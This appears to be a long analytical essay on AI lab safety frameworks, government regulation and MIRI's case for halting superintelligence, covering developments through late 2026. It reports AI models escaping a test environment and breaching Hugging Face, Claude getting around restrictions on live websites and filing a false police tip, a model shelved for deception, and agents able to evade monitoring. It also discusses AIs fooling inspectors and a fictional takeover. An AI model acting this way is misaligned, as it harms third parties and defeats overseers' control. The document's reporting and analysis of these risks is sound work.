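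Many people felt cheated by the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that some observers now consider such commitments worthless. In a second post, he wrote that people had relied on the promises when making important decisions, and he called the new version a plan of action because Anthropic can change it at any time.

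Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, gave the best defence of revising such policies before this dispute began. He argued that rigorous risk management for AI could take decades to mature, so companies should publish rough commitments early and improve them, as they do with software. In his view, critics should worry less about missing rigour and more about how often a company revises its rules and whether it resolves the open questions. This is a good argument for replacing a bad test, but not for removing the consequence of failing it. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a company changed its rules because it learned something or because it gave way to pressure. By its own account, Anthropic dropped its promise before it had faced the choice of pausing alone.

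In exchange, Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a list of safety goals with target dates. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic met one of these goals three months early, in October 2026, by building an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund welcomed the added transparency but noted that Anthropic still reports on itself, and that other companies might take the change as permission to weaken their own commitments.

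### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

Other companies had already allowed for competition in their rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, graded models from low to critical in four areas of risk. OpenAI would not release a model that was still graded above medium after safeguards were applied, or continue developing one still graded above high. In April 2025 it replaced the four grades with two, high and critical, and stopped tracking the risk that a model could persuade people on a large scale. It also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided it said so publicly.

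Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed in May 2024. It lists "critical capability levels" in areas such as biology, hacking and AI research, and matches them with security and deployment measures. Since February 2025, Google DeepMind has described these measures partly as recommendations for the whole industry, because they will protect society only if all the relevant companies adopt them. All three companies had therefore made some allowance for competition before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Anthropic's allowance came first, in a footnote of October 2024.

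This history gives mixed support to Anthropic's hope for a "race to the top". OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's, and legislators later drew on them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes one way Anthropic influences other companies. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. But this influence is strongest on practices that attract recruits or customers. A promise to stop training attracts neither, and by 2026 none of the three companies was offering an unconditional one.

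Amodei also concedes that the leading company does more to push others to improve their safety practices, but accelerates the field. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is encouraging two races, one towards safer practice and one towards superintelligence. The safer practice isn't worth the acceleration if even the best company's precautions are inadequate, and Amodei admits that a company can still set an example from second place.

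### OpenAI's restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

OpenAI changed its safety rules and also how its owners share its profits. In October 2025 it finished converting its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The conversion removed the cap on investors' returns. The foundation now owns about a quarter of the company however valuable it becomes, though it has a right to more shares if the value rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

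The foundation kept the power to appoint and dismiss the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, obtained some protections before they let the plan go ahead. On safety, directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, and the foundation's safety committee can stop a release. Parts of OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft depend on OpenAI announcing that it has built AGI, and an independent panel must confirm any such announcement. These are stronger written powers than the nonprofit had in 2023, but they do not prevent staff from threatening to leave, which is what defeated the board that November.

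Elon Musk had sued to hold OpenAI to its nonprofit origins. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding. The verdict removed the main legal threat to OpenAI's new structure but did not settle whether the company's leaders had betrayed the purpose of Musk's donations.

### Models the companies held back

Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good at hacking, so in April 2026 the company limited it to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software. In June it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back since February and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A company interested only in revenue would be unlikely to have done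 this. But Anthropic's framework has no threshold for hacking, so although the decision is evidence that its leaders can be cautious, it doesn't show that the framework constrains them.

OpenAI's rules seem to have mattered more that summer. On 18 August, the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that its coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold, and suspended many other jobs until it could move them to more secure computers. New monitoring added an estimated 20% to the cost of running the models it covered. ANI's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* quotes Altman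 as saying that the whole field would have to agree on shared standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime".

The threshold changed the conditions of release more than it prevented release. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, when *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that the company had also stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because it was short of computing power. A company gives up less by pausing training during such a shortage, because it can use the idle machines to serve customers.

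Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. Withholding a nearly finished product because of such results is what one would expect if the safety-minded builder argument is right. But OpenAI gave up little, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It also set the standard and judged the results itself, so outsiders can't tell how bad a model has to be to fail.

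On 30 November Anthropic announced its own restrictions. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January at the earliest, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that it was moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that it had also paused the release of new frontier models to the general public.

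Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. Work on alignment and security is exempt, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies. Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days on everyone. If a new model makes research twice as fast as the old one did, a 14-day wait delays research by seven days, because researchers can still do half as much work with the old model. A 90-day wait would delay it by 45 days.

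Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check the new one. The company's products had still appeared on time, including Claude Fable 5.2, which came out ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading. But the delay was probably real, because Anthropic had already disclosed it as a business risk in the prospectus it filed in October, where a false statement could have serious legal consequences. Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. The shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, although the rise is hard to interpret because index funds had to buy the stock that day. Because the delay cost Anthropic so little, it also doesn't show what the company would do if caution were expensive.

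### Agents outside their test environments

Some of the most serious failures of 2026 happened before release, during the testing that the frameworks require. In July OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards to measure how well they could hack. Gokmen reports in *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing, carried out cyberattack* (2026) that the models got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for information that would help them with the test.

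Hugging Face was the first to announce the break-in, on 16 July, but did not know who was behind it. OpenAI, which ran the test, said on 21 July that its models were responsible, according to Metz in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*.

In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. *Fortune* described a case from July in which a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police said it was unacceptable that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report this.

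As far as anyone has said, these incidents did little lasting damage. They matter because the companies were slow to notice what their own systems were doing, and a framework is useless against behaviour that nobody notices. They also expose a gap in the frameworks. Many of the strictest conditions apply to release, but a company has to let a model try something dangerous to find out whether it can do it, often with fewer safeguards than customers get. Anthropic had recognised in 2023 that a model could be dangerous merely by existing, but it expected the main danger at Level 3 to be someone stealing the model.

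In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that requires its models to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than get around the rules to complete it. Claude had failed to do almost exactly that. *THE Journal* reported that Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Writing such a rule is also easier than getting models to follow it, since OpenAI and Anthropic had not asked their models to attack anyone outside the tests.

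Outside graders have been unimpressed with the companies' safety work for some time. In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of December 2025, independent experts marked eight companies, giving Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. No company received more than a D for its plans to control AI that is smarter than people. The institute isn't a neutral sponsor, because it campaigns against a race to superintelligence, but the index gave better marks to the companies whose founders talked most about safety. They did better than Meta and xAI, which gives the safety-minded builders' argument some support, though the marks are less reassuring about whether even the best company is good enough. In November 2026, Nolan reports, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic, which had the highest mark, was not a safe AI lab.

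### Assessors inside the companies

Since companies have been marking their own tests, both OpenAI and Anthropic have begun letting outsiders watch. They allow them to publish different things:

| Company | Assessors | Access | What they may publish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six METR staff | Similar to an employee's | Their own reports. Anthropic can't veto them but can require narrow redactions |
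| OpenAI, from November 2026 | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | Within a scope agreed with each | Their own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access than it gives METR, and more limited rights to publish. Even METR's rights have proved less useful than they appear, because Anthropic heavily redacted METR's study of the company's research. Zvi thinks both companies have fallen short of the employee-like access they promised, mainly because they have trade secrets to protect.

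The arrangement can still reveal information that a company would not volunteer. Before OpenAI's formal agreements, researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents. METR reported in October 2026 that agents could have avoided the monitoring in several ways, and that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs at all when the tests began. OpenAI now monitors all of those runs for its most capable models.

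Anthropic likened the METR staff to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, which makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is. A bank examiner has the backing of a government that can fine or close the bank. METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, and it can embarrass the company but can't stop a training run.

### Asking governments for control

Both companies now say they can't solve the problem alone. In September 2026 Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Amodei proposes a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and audits, outside evaluators with employee-like access, limits on using AI to improve AI, and some control over the overall pace of AI development. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic intends to publish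 detailed policies on pace in January 2027.

Some American states have already made part of the voluntary system compulsory:

- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers.
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.
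- Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require annual independent audits.

These laws make it harder for a company to abandon its framework quietly, but they let the company decide most of what the framework says. Anthropic now keeps a separate compliance framework alongside its main policy. Zvi worries that a company could write one document to satisfy the law and another that it intends to follow. The penalties are also small. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the law covers.

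Amodei had defended the states' right to make such laws. When Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI in June 2025, he called it "far too blunt an instrument", according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. But on 16 October 2026, *Politico* published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which would have overridden some state laws. Under the bill, evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by proving to a court that a catastrophe was imminent.

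Safety advocates considered the draft bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Its biggest flaw is the standard of proof. Anthropic had said in February that its own specialists often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and a court would need much stronger evidence than those specialists had. Anthropic called the draft's wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. Six weeks later Amodei argued that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. He may have held that view throughout and let a badly drafted bill circulate, or the criticism may have changed his mind.

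The federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 the companies signed a set of them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so for the first month the auditors may have little to audit against except the companies' own rules.

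## The founders' case for stopping, 2022 to 2026

MIRI had given up on its own solution before any company published a safety framework. Nate Soares, who then ran the institute, wrote in December 2020 that the research push it began in 2017 had "largely failed", according to MIRI's 2024 strategy update. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". Within two years MIRI, which had once intended to build the first superintelligence itself, was asking governments to make sure that nobody built one.

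### One try at a very large task

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) listed dozens of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. He would accept a powerful AGI that carried out one enormous task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought alignment was solvable in principle, and that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Without it, he argued, they would have to learn from their mistakes and might not survive the first serious one.

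Much of the list supports one line of reasoning:

1. About two years after one project becomes able to destroy the world, several others will be able to as well.
2. The first project therefore has to use its AGI to stop the rest. Yudkowsky called this a "pivotal act", and his usual example was burning all the world's GPUs.
3. An AI that could do that could also kill everyone.
4. Developers can only correct mistakes they survive, so they have to train the AI while it is weak and hope that it still behaves well once it is strong.
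5. It probably won't, because an AI's abilities carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour does.

Step 5 depends on a difference between beliefs and goals. If an AI has a false belief about the strength of steel, its bridges fall down and it corrects the belief. If it wants its inspectors' approval and doesn't care about safe bridges, it will build the same bridges as an AI that does care, and earn the same reward, for as long as the inspectors can spot a bad one. Training doesn't correct the goal, and the difference appears only when the AI can fool the inspectors.

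Step 2 is the one that politics could change. If governments stopped the other projects, nobody would need an AI powerful enough to do it. Yudkowsky rejected this in 2022 because GPUs were everywhere and researchers kept publishing better algorithms. He wrote that even if every powerful group held back, that would only postpone the deadline unless both hardware and software progress stopped completely worldwide. He treated such a halt as hopeless, but three years later his colleagues drafted an agreement to bring it about.

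### "Shut it all down"

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky didn't sign it because he thought it asked for too little. In TIME he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wrote that governments should shut down the large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. He also wrote that they should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

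Some readers thought he was proposing nuclear strikes. He answered that he meant conventional attacks on data centres, including those in nuclear-armed countries that had not signed the agreement. He wanted the allies to announce this well in advance, because countries can end up at war when they misjudge what others will fight over. He cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent, although Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

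A commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a forum discussion of the article, thought the plan made sense for someone who put the chance of doom above 99%, but was "absolutely insane" for anyone who put it below 20%. The answer also depends on how likely the plan is to cause a nuclear war and how much it would reduce the risk of extinction. A 20% chance of extinction would justify a small risk of nuclear war to remove it, but not a large one to reduce it slightly.

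Yudkowsky did not expect any government to adopt his proposal. But his article was TIME's most visited page for a week, and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic soon signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Later that year Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, opened a forum on AI by asking attendees how likely they thought doom was.

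This reception changed MIRI's plans. In its 2024 update it put policy and public communication ahead of research, and its main aim became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. If that proved impossible for now, it wanted governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to halt AI development later. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that the institute had become more pessimistic about alignment and "relatively speaking" more hopeful about governments. MIRI still called policy work very unlikely to save humanity, but thought every other plan it knew of looked worse. By December, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments suspended frontier research.

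Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI researcher, dissented in a footnote to the strategy update. She expected little regulation within one to three years, and thought MIRI would achieve more by giving regulators and AI companies better technical evidence. A commenter objected that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, too few to conclude that the problem is out of reach.

MIRI still hopes, as it did when it started in 2000, that humanity will eventually develop superintelligence. The update says it would be "an enormous tragedy" if that never happened. Soares and Yudkowsky think people should first make themselves smarter, for example by running human minds on computers, and leave alignment to those smarter people.

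### The argument of the book

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025, and it appeared on the *New York Times* bestseller list in October. They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. The book's argument can be set out in six premises:

1. Companies are trying to build superintelligence, no law of physics forbids it, and someone will eventually succeed.
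2. Engineers grow modern AI and do not design it. They run a training process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, and nobody can read an AI's goals in those numbers or write new ones in.
3. Training an AI to succeed at difficult tasks makes it pursue goals, but doesn't determine which goals.
4. Most of the goals it might end up with are easier to achieve without people in the way.
5. In a conflict with humanity, a superintelligence would win.
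6. People get no second attempt, because the first failure kills them.

**Premise 2** is the least controversial. Developers can find some patterns in a model that correspond to particular ideas, but they can't yet check its goals the way an engineer checks a circuit diagram.

**Premise 3** relies on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who ate well and had children, but it produced people who like ice cream and use contraception. Sugar and fat were good signs of nourishment until people learned to make junk food. In the same way, an AI trained to be helpful might learn to pursue something that was only correlated with helpfulness during training.

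Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, replies that no engineer was supervising evolution, whereas AI developers can pause training, set clever tests and change the process. The difference is real, and supervision helps most while the AI is too weak to recognise the tests. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that an AI able to recognise the tests would pass them regardless of its goals.

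To support **premise 5**, Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. They also tell a story about an AI called Sable that steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and eventually invents self-replicating factories. Kraus points out that the story also shows where people could stop Sable. Better security at the company and at biology laboratories would make the first steps much harder, and cheaper AIs could read everything Sable wrote. These defences should help against an AI slightly more capable than people, but the two sides disagree about whether they would hold against one that is far more capable.

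Kraus also doubts that the rest of the world would react as little as it does in the story. There, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, yet its makers do no real safety testing, governments have no meaningful AI laws, and intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers. By November 2026, companies had safety frameworks and had held models back, and OpenAI had admitted that its models were behind the break-in at Hugging Face, five days after Hugging Face announced it. So Kraus was right that people would notice more than they do in the story, but Hugging Face depended on OpenAI to find out who was responsible.

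### Serious risk without near-certainty

MIRI's *The Problem* puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments don't respond aggressively and soon. An estimate that high requires every step leading to extinction to be very likely. Suppose extinction requires that alignment fails, that the AI then tries to take over, and that it succeeds. If each is 90% likely given the ones before, the chance of all three is 0.9³, or about 73%. For that chance to reach 90%, each would have to be about 97% likely.

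The calculation changes if people keep building such systems. If each one has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten does so is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

The risks would not be independent if the first safe superintelligence helped to guard against the rest. The total risk would then be lower, but the first superintelligence would be carrying out something like the pivotal act that Yudkowsky had in mind.

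The most useful criticism comes from *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a review by an AI safety researcher who used to work with Yudkowsky and Soares. The reviewer largely accepts that a superintelligence built with current techniques, in a world like today's, would be extremely dangerous, but objects that Yudkowsky and Soares often write as if *any* superintelligence would kill everyone. To support the broader claim, they have to show either that superintelligence will arrive before much else changes or that the changes won't help. By the time anyone can build it, researchers may have spent years working with very capable AIs and seeing them misbehave. The reviewer thinks the book hardly discusses the many chances those years would offer to reduce the risk.

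The biggest of those chances is to have AI do much of the alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI clever enough to solve the problem would be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell a correct solution from a wrong one. A commenter on the review compared the plan to going from alchemy to a successful first moon landing in about three years, and judged it "only moderately crazy". The plan looks more reasonable if the work divides into small pieces that people can check than if everything depends on one theory that nobody can test before it has to work.

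William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, put the risk of an AI takeover at "high, but not extremely high (e.g. 1%-40%)". In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he favoured doing many things that each help a bit, including measures to slow an intelligence explosion. He did not see why Yudkowsky and Soares were so confident that only a global moratorium would make a meaningful difference. He also expected a milder explosion than they feared, in which fully automating AI research would compress three to five years of progress into one year. He gave a much larger explosion a 10% to 20% chance.

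MacAskill worried that the message could backfire. He had tried to persuade someone who could have doubled charitable spending on AI safety, but this person thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI, considered that a dumb idea and was annoyed to hear it again. MIRI, by contrast, thinks the public is tired of carefully tested messages and might act on a blunt one, according to Scott Alexander's *Book Review*. Both could be right about different audiences, since a message that appeals to a voter who dislikes AI companies may put off a donor who wants a practical project.

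Bensinger, the MIRI employee whose post MacAskill was answering, thought the two men agreed on what mattered most, including closely monitoring computing power and having the option of a halt. That seems correct, because someone who puts the risk at 20% can support a halt for the same reason as someone who puts it at 95%, provided the halt would work and wouldn't create dangers of its own. The difference between their estimates matters more when the halt carries risks, as one enforced by airstrikes, which Yudkowsky proposed, would.

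### How a halt would work

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, worked out MIRI's proposal in detail. They argue from a much lower figure than MIRI's own, because they think even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country, and its central rule would limit how many arithmetic operations anyone could use to train a model:

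| Operations used in training | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |

The agreement's upper limit is low enough that it would have ruled out training DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised AI, such as systems for self-driving cars.

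Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing AI chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. If each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 would take about a week to pass the lower threshold and two years to pass the upper one. A single hidden cluster therefore poses little danger, but a hundred linked together could pass the upper threshold in about a week.

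Countries would also ban research that makes general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but argue that a limit on chips would fail without it. They cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take fewer than 10²⁴ in a little over four years. Without the ban, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were possible. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, so governments could check on them through interviews and whistleblower programmes.

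Countries would enforce the halt first with diplomacy, export controls and sanctions, and could then use other means to disrupt a project aimed at superintelligence. The halt might last decades. Before lifting it, governments might require a field of alignment research with years of proven success, agreement among experts that the methods would work on superintelligence, and a single project that the whole world could monitor.

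All this gives governments a lot of power over researchers and computers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because one to ten people could end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. That is a good answer if superintelligence is close, but otherwise the surveillance would begin decades before the danger it was meant to prevent.

The proposal may also be out of date already. Scher and colleagues wanted a halt before anyone trained an AI that could substantially automate AI research, because once one existed, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. AI now does a growing share of the leading companies' research, though not yet the most important parts, so a halt agreed today would probably need some of the more intrusive controls that the proposal was meant to avoid.

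### Whether delay still leads to worse hands

In 2000 Yudkowsky opposed suppressing technology, partly because he thought bans leave it to worse people. MIRI still accepts part of this argument. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a deal between the two countries without global enforcement would probably last only a couple of years before someone else caught up.

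The founders have changed their view of how safe AI would be if a careful builder made it. The test for whether MIRI should have launched its own AI also applies to a halt, which is better than building when *d* > (1 − *q*) × *r*. As before, *d* is the chance that a careful builder's AI causes a catastrophe and *r* is the chance that a rival's does, but *q* is now the chance that the halt works.

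If *d* and *r* are both 0.95, as they roughly are for Yudkowsky, any halt with a chance of working is better than building. On this view, it doesn't matter who builds AGI, because nobody could control it. If a careful builder could get *d* down to 0.2 while a rival's risk stayed at 0.5, a halt would need more than a 60% chance of success to be the better choice.

The old argument therefore holds if careful builders are much safer than their rivals and a ban would miss those rivals. In 2000 a ban looked likely to miss them, because Yudkowsky expected a small team to write a seed AI, and no inspector could have found every small team. The case for a halt depends on frontier AI continuing to need thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. It has needed them so far, but that dependence weakens as algorithms improve.

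Researchers would also have to use the time a halt gave them well. Yudkowsky used to argue that delay changed nothing except how many people died of old age. MIRI now wants researchers to spend the delay learning how to align a superintelligence, or how to make people smart enough to do it. If they made no progress, governments would have to keep up the inspections indefinitely, and Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders might come to fear a secret project enough to abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves.

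### How far the demand has spread

In *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, also argued for closing "the gates to AGI and superintelligence". He objects mainly to systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and wants developers to build powerful tools that lack at least one of the three. His proposal revives Karnofsky's idea of tool AI and adds laws to keep people from turning the tools into agents.

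In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, not to be lifted until there is strong public support and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do the work safely and keep control of the result. Tens of thousands of people had signed by late 2025, including the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the political strategist Steve Bannon. People who disagree about almost everything else could sign it because it is short, partly because it doesn't specify who would judge the consensus or how anyone would enforce the ban. It also doesn't cover AGI, so a company could comply and still come very close to building superintelligence.

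Senator Bernie Sanders called in December 2025 for a moratorium on building new AI data centres. That would slow the growth of computing power, but companies could still train models on the chips they have and improve their algorithms. MIRI's limits on research are meant to close that gap.

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. Our World in Data compared five surveys that November, and in all of them more Americans were negative than positive about AI. In one, a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. These answers support slowing down more clearly than a ban. Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still oppose a halt of several decades, inspectors in data centres or a confrontation with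 a country that refuses to sign. The polls also cover only one of the two countries whose governments would have to lead the agreement.

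## Who claims the name today, and how scholars judge its influence

Hardly anyone calls themselves a Singularitarian in 2026. Fisher and Severini describe Kurzweil as an avowed Singularitarian, and David Wood, a British futurist, puts the word on his business card. But the heads of several AI companies now say the Singularity has begun, and US federal agencies have orders to call all AI "Super Intelligence".

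### David Wood's stance

In Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, Wood hopes that more and more people will come to call themselves Singularitarians. He means people who accept six claims:

1. AGI is possible.
2. It could arrive within a few decades.
3. It would fundamentally change human life, and whoever has it first may dominate everyone else.
4. Once it starts to emerge, people will find it very hard to control.
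5. Some of the possible outcomes are terrible, because an AGI would not automatically care about people.
6. Other possible outcomes are wonderful.

Wood defends the possibility of AGI by pointing out that brains obey the laws of physics, so researchers who understand the brain better can copy more of what it does. Some sceptics reply that they can't imagine how a machine could have general intelligence. Wood compares them to an audience that can't work out how a trick is done and concludes that the magician has real powers.

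Wood's argument about dates relies on aviation. In April 1902 the physicist Lord Kelvin told a reporter that no aeroplane would ever be practically successful. The Wright brothers flew the next year, and two British airmen crossed the Atlantic non-stop in 1919. This example shows that an eminent sceptic can be badly wrong, but not how often that happens. Experts can also be too optimistic, as many physicists were in the 1950s when they expected fusion power within a few decades. Wood himself concludes only that nobody can rule any date in or out.

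Wood also compares the first military power with AGI to the United States in 1945, when the threat of more atomic bombs helped make Japan surrender. But the United States did not make the Soviet Union surrender, even though no other country had the bomb for another four years. To dominate everyone, a leader needs a very large advantage and the will to use it.

He gives four reasons not to expect a superintelligence to have superior ethics. Clever people are not reliably good. An AGI's idea of perfect ethics might permit it to kill humans painlessly, as builders destroy ant colonies that are in their way. The AGIs that people actually build may have faults that an ideal one would not. And a company in a hurry to be first might decide that the safeguards letting its AGI refuse harmful orders are unnecessary, and disable them. This last reason applies even if intelligence does bring better ethics.

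Wood uses the movement's name for something quite different from what Yudkowsky described in the Principles of 2000:

| Question | Principles of 2000 | Wood's stance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What makes someone a Singularitarian? | Wanting greater-than-human intelligence and working to create it | Accepting certain views about AGI |
| Does greater intelligence bring better ethics? | Probably, though perhaps not human kindness | Nobody should count on it |
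| Will the first builder dominate? | Yudkowsky doubted it | Quite possibly |
| How should people respond to the danger? | Create a superintelligence before a superweapon | Put controls in place before AGI exists |

A person can meet Wood's definition by holding his six views without acting on them, which would have disqualified them in 2000. Wood himself does more, and has his own set of "Singularity Principles" for managing the technology. His definition is closer to the one from 1991, which covered anyone who believed in the concept of a Singularity. It also fits people who agree on little else. Both Yudkowsky, who asks governments to forbid superintelligence, and an Anthropic employee who is helping to build it could accept all six claims.

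Wood thinks only a small minority hold the Singularitarian stance, and he partly blames hype and other distortions, which he calls the "Singularity Shadow". He is right that few people use the name, but the views are much more common. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

### Executives take up the word

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote on 10 June 2025 that "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". He added that it was so far much less weird than one would expect. In *Past the event horizon?*, Kahn (2025) took the event horizon to mean the point where AI begins to improve itself, and reported a heated debate on social media about whether Altman was right.

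Vinge thought nobody could predict what came after the event horizon. In the essay where he used this image, Altman predicted that AI would keep improving gradually and that people would get used to each new ability. He took the image from one school of thought about the Singularity and the forecast from another. By July 2026 he was telling a podcast that "We are now, like, in the singularity". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, points out that if the Singularity is gradual, as Altman describes it, people could treat each new ability as another sign that the transformation has arrived. That makes his claim very hard to disprove.

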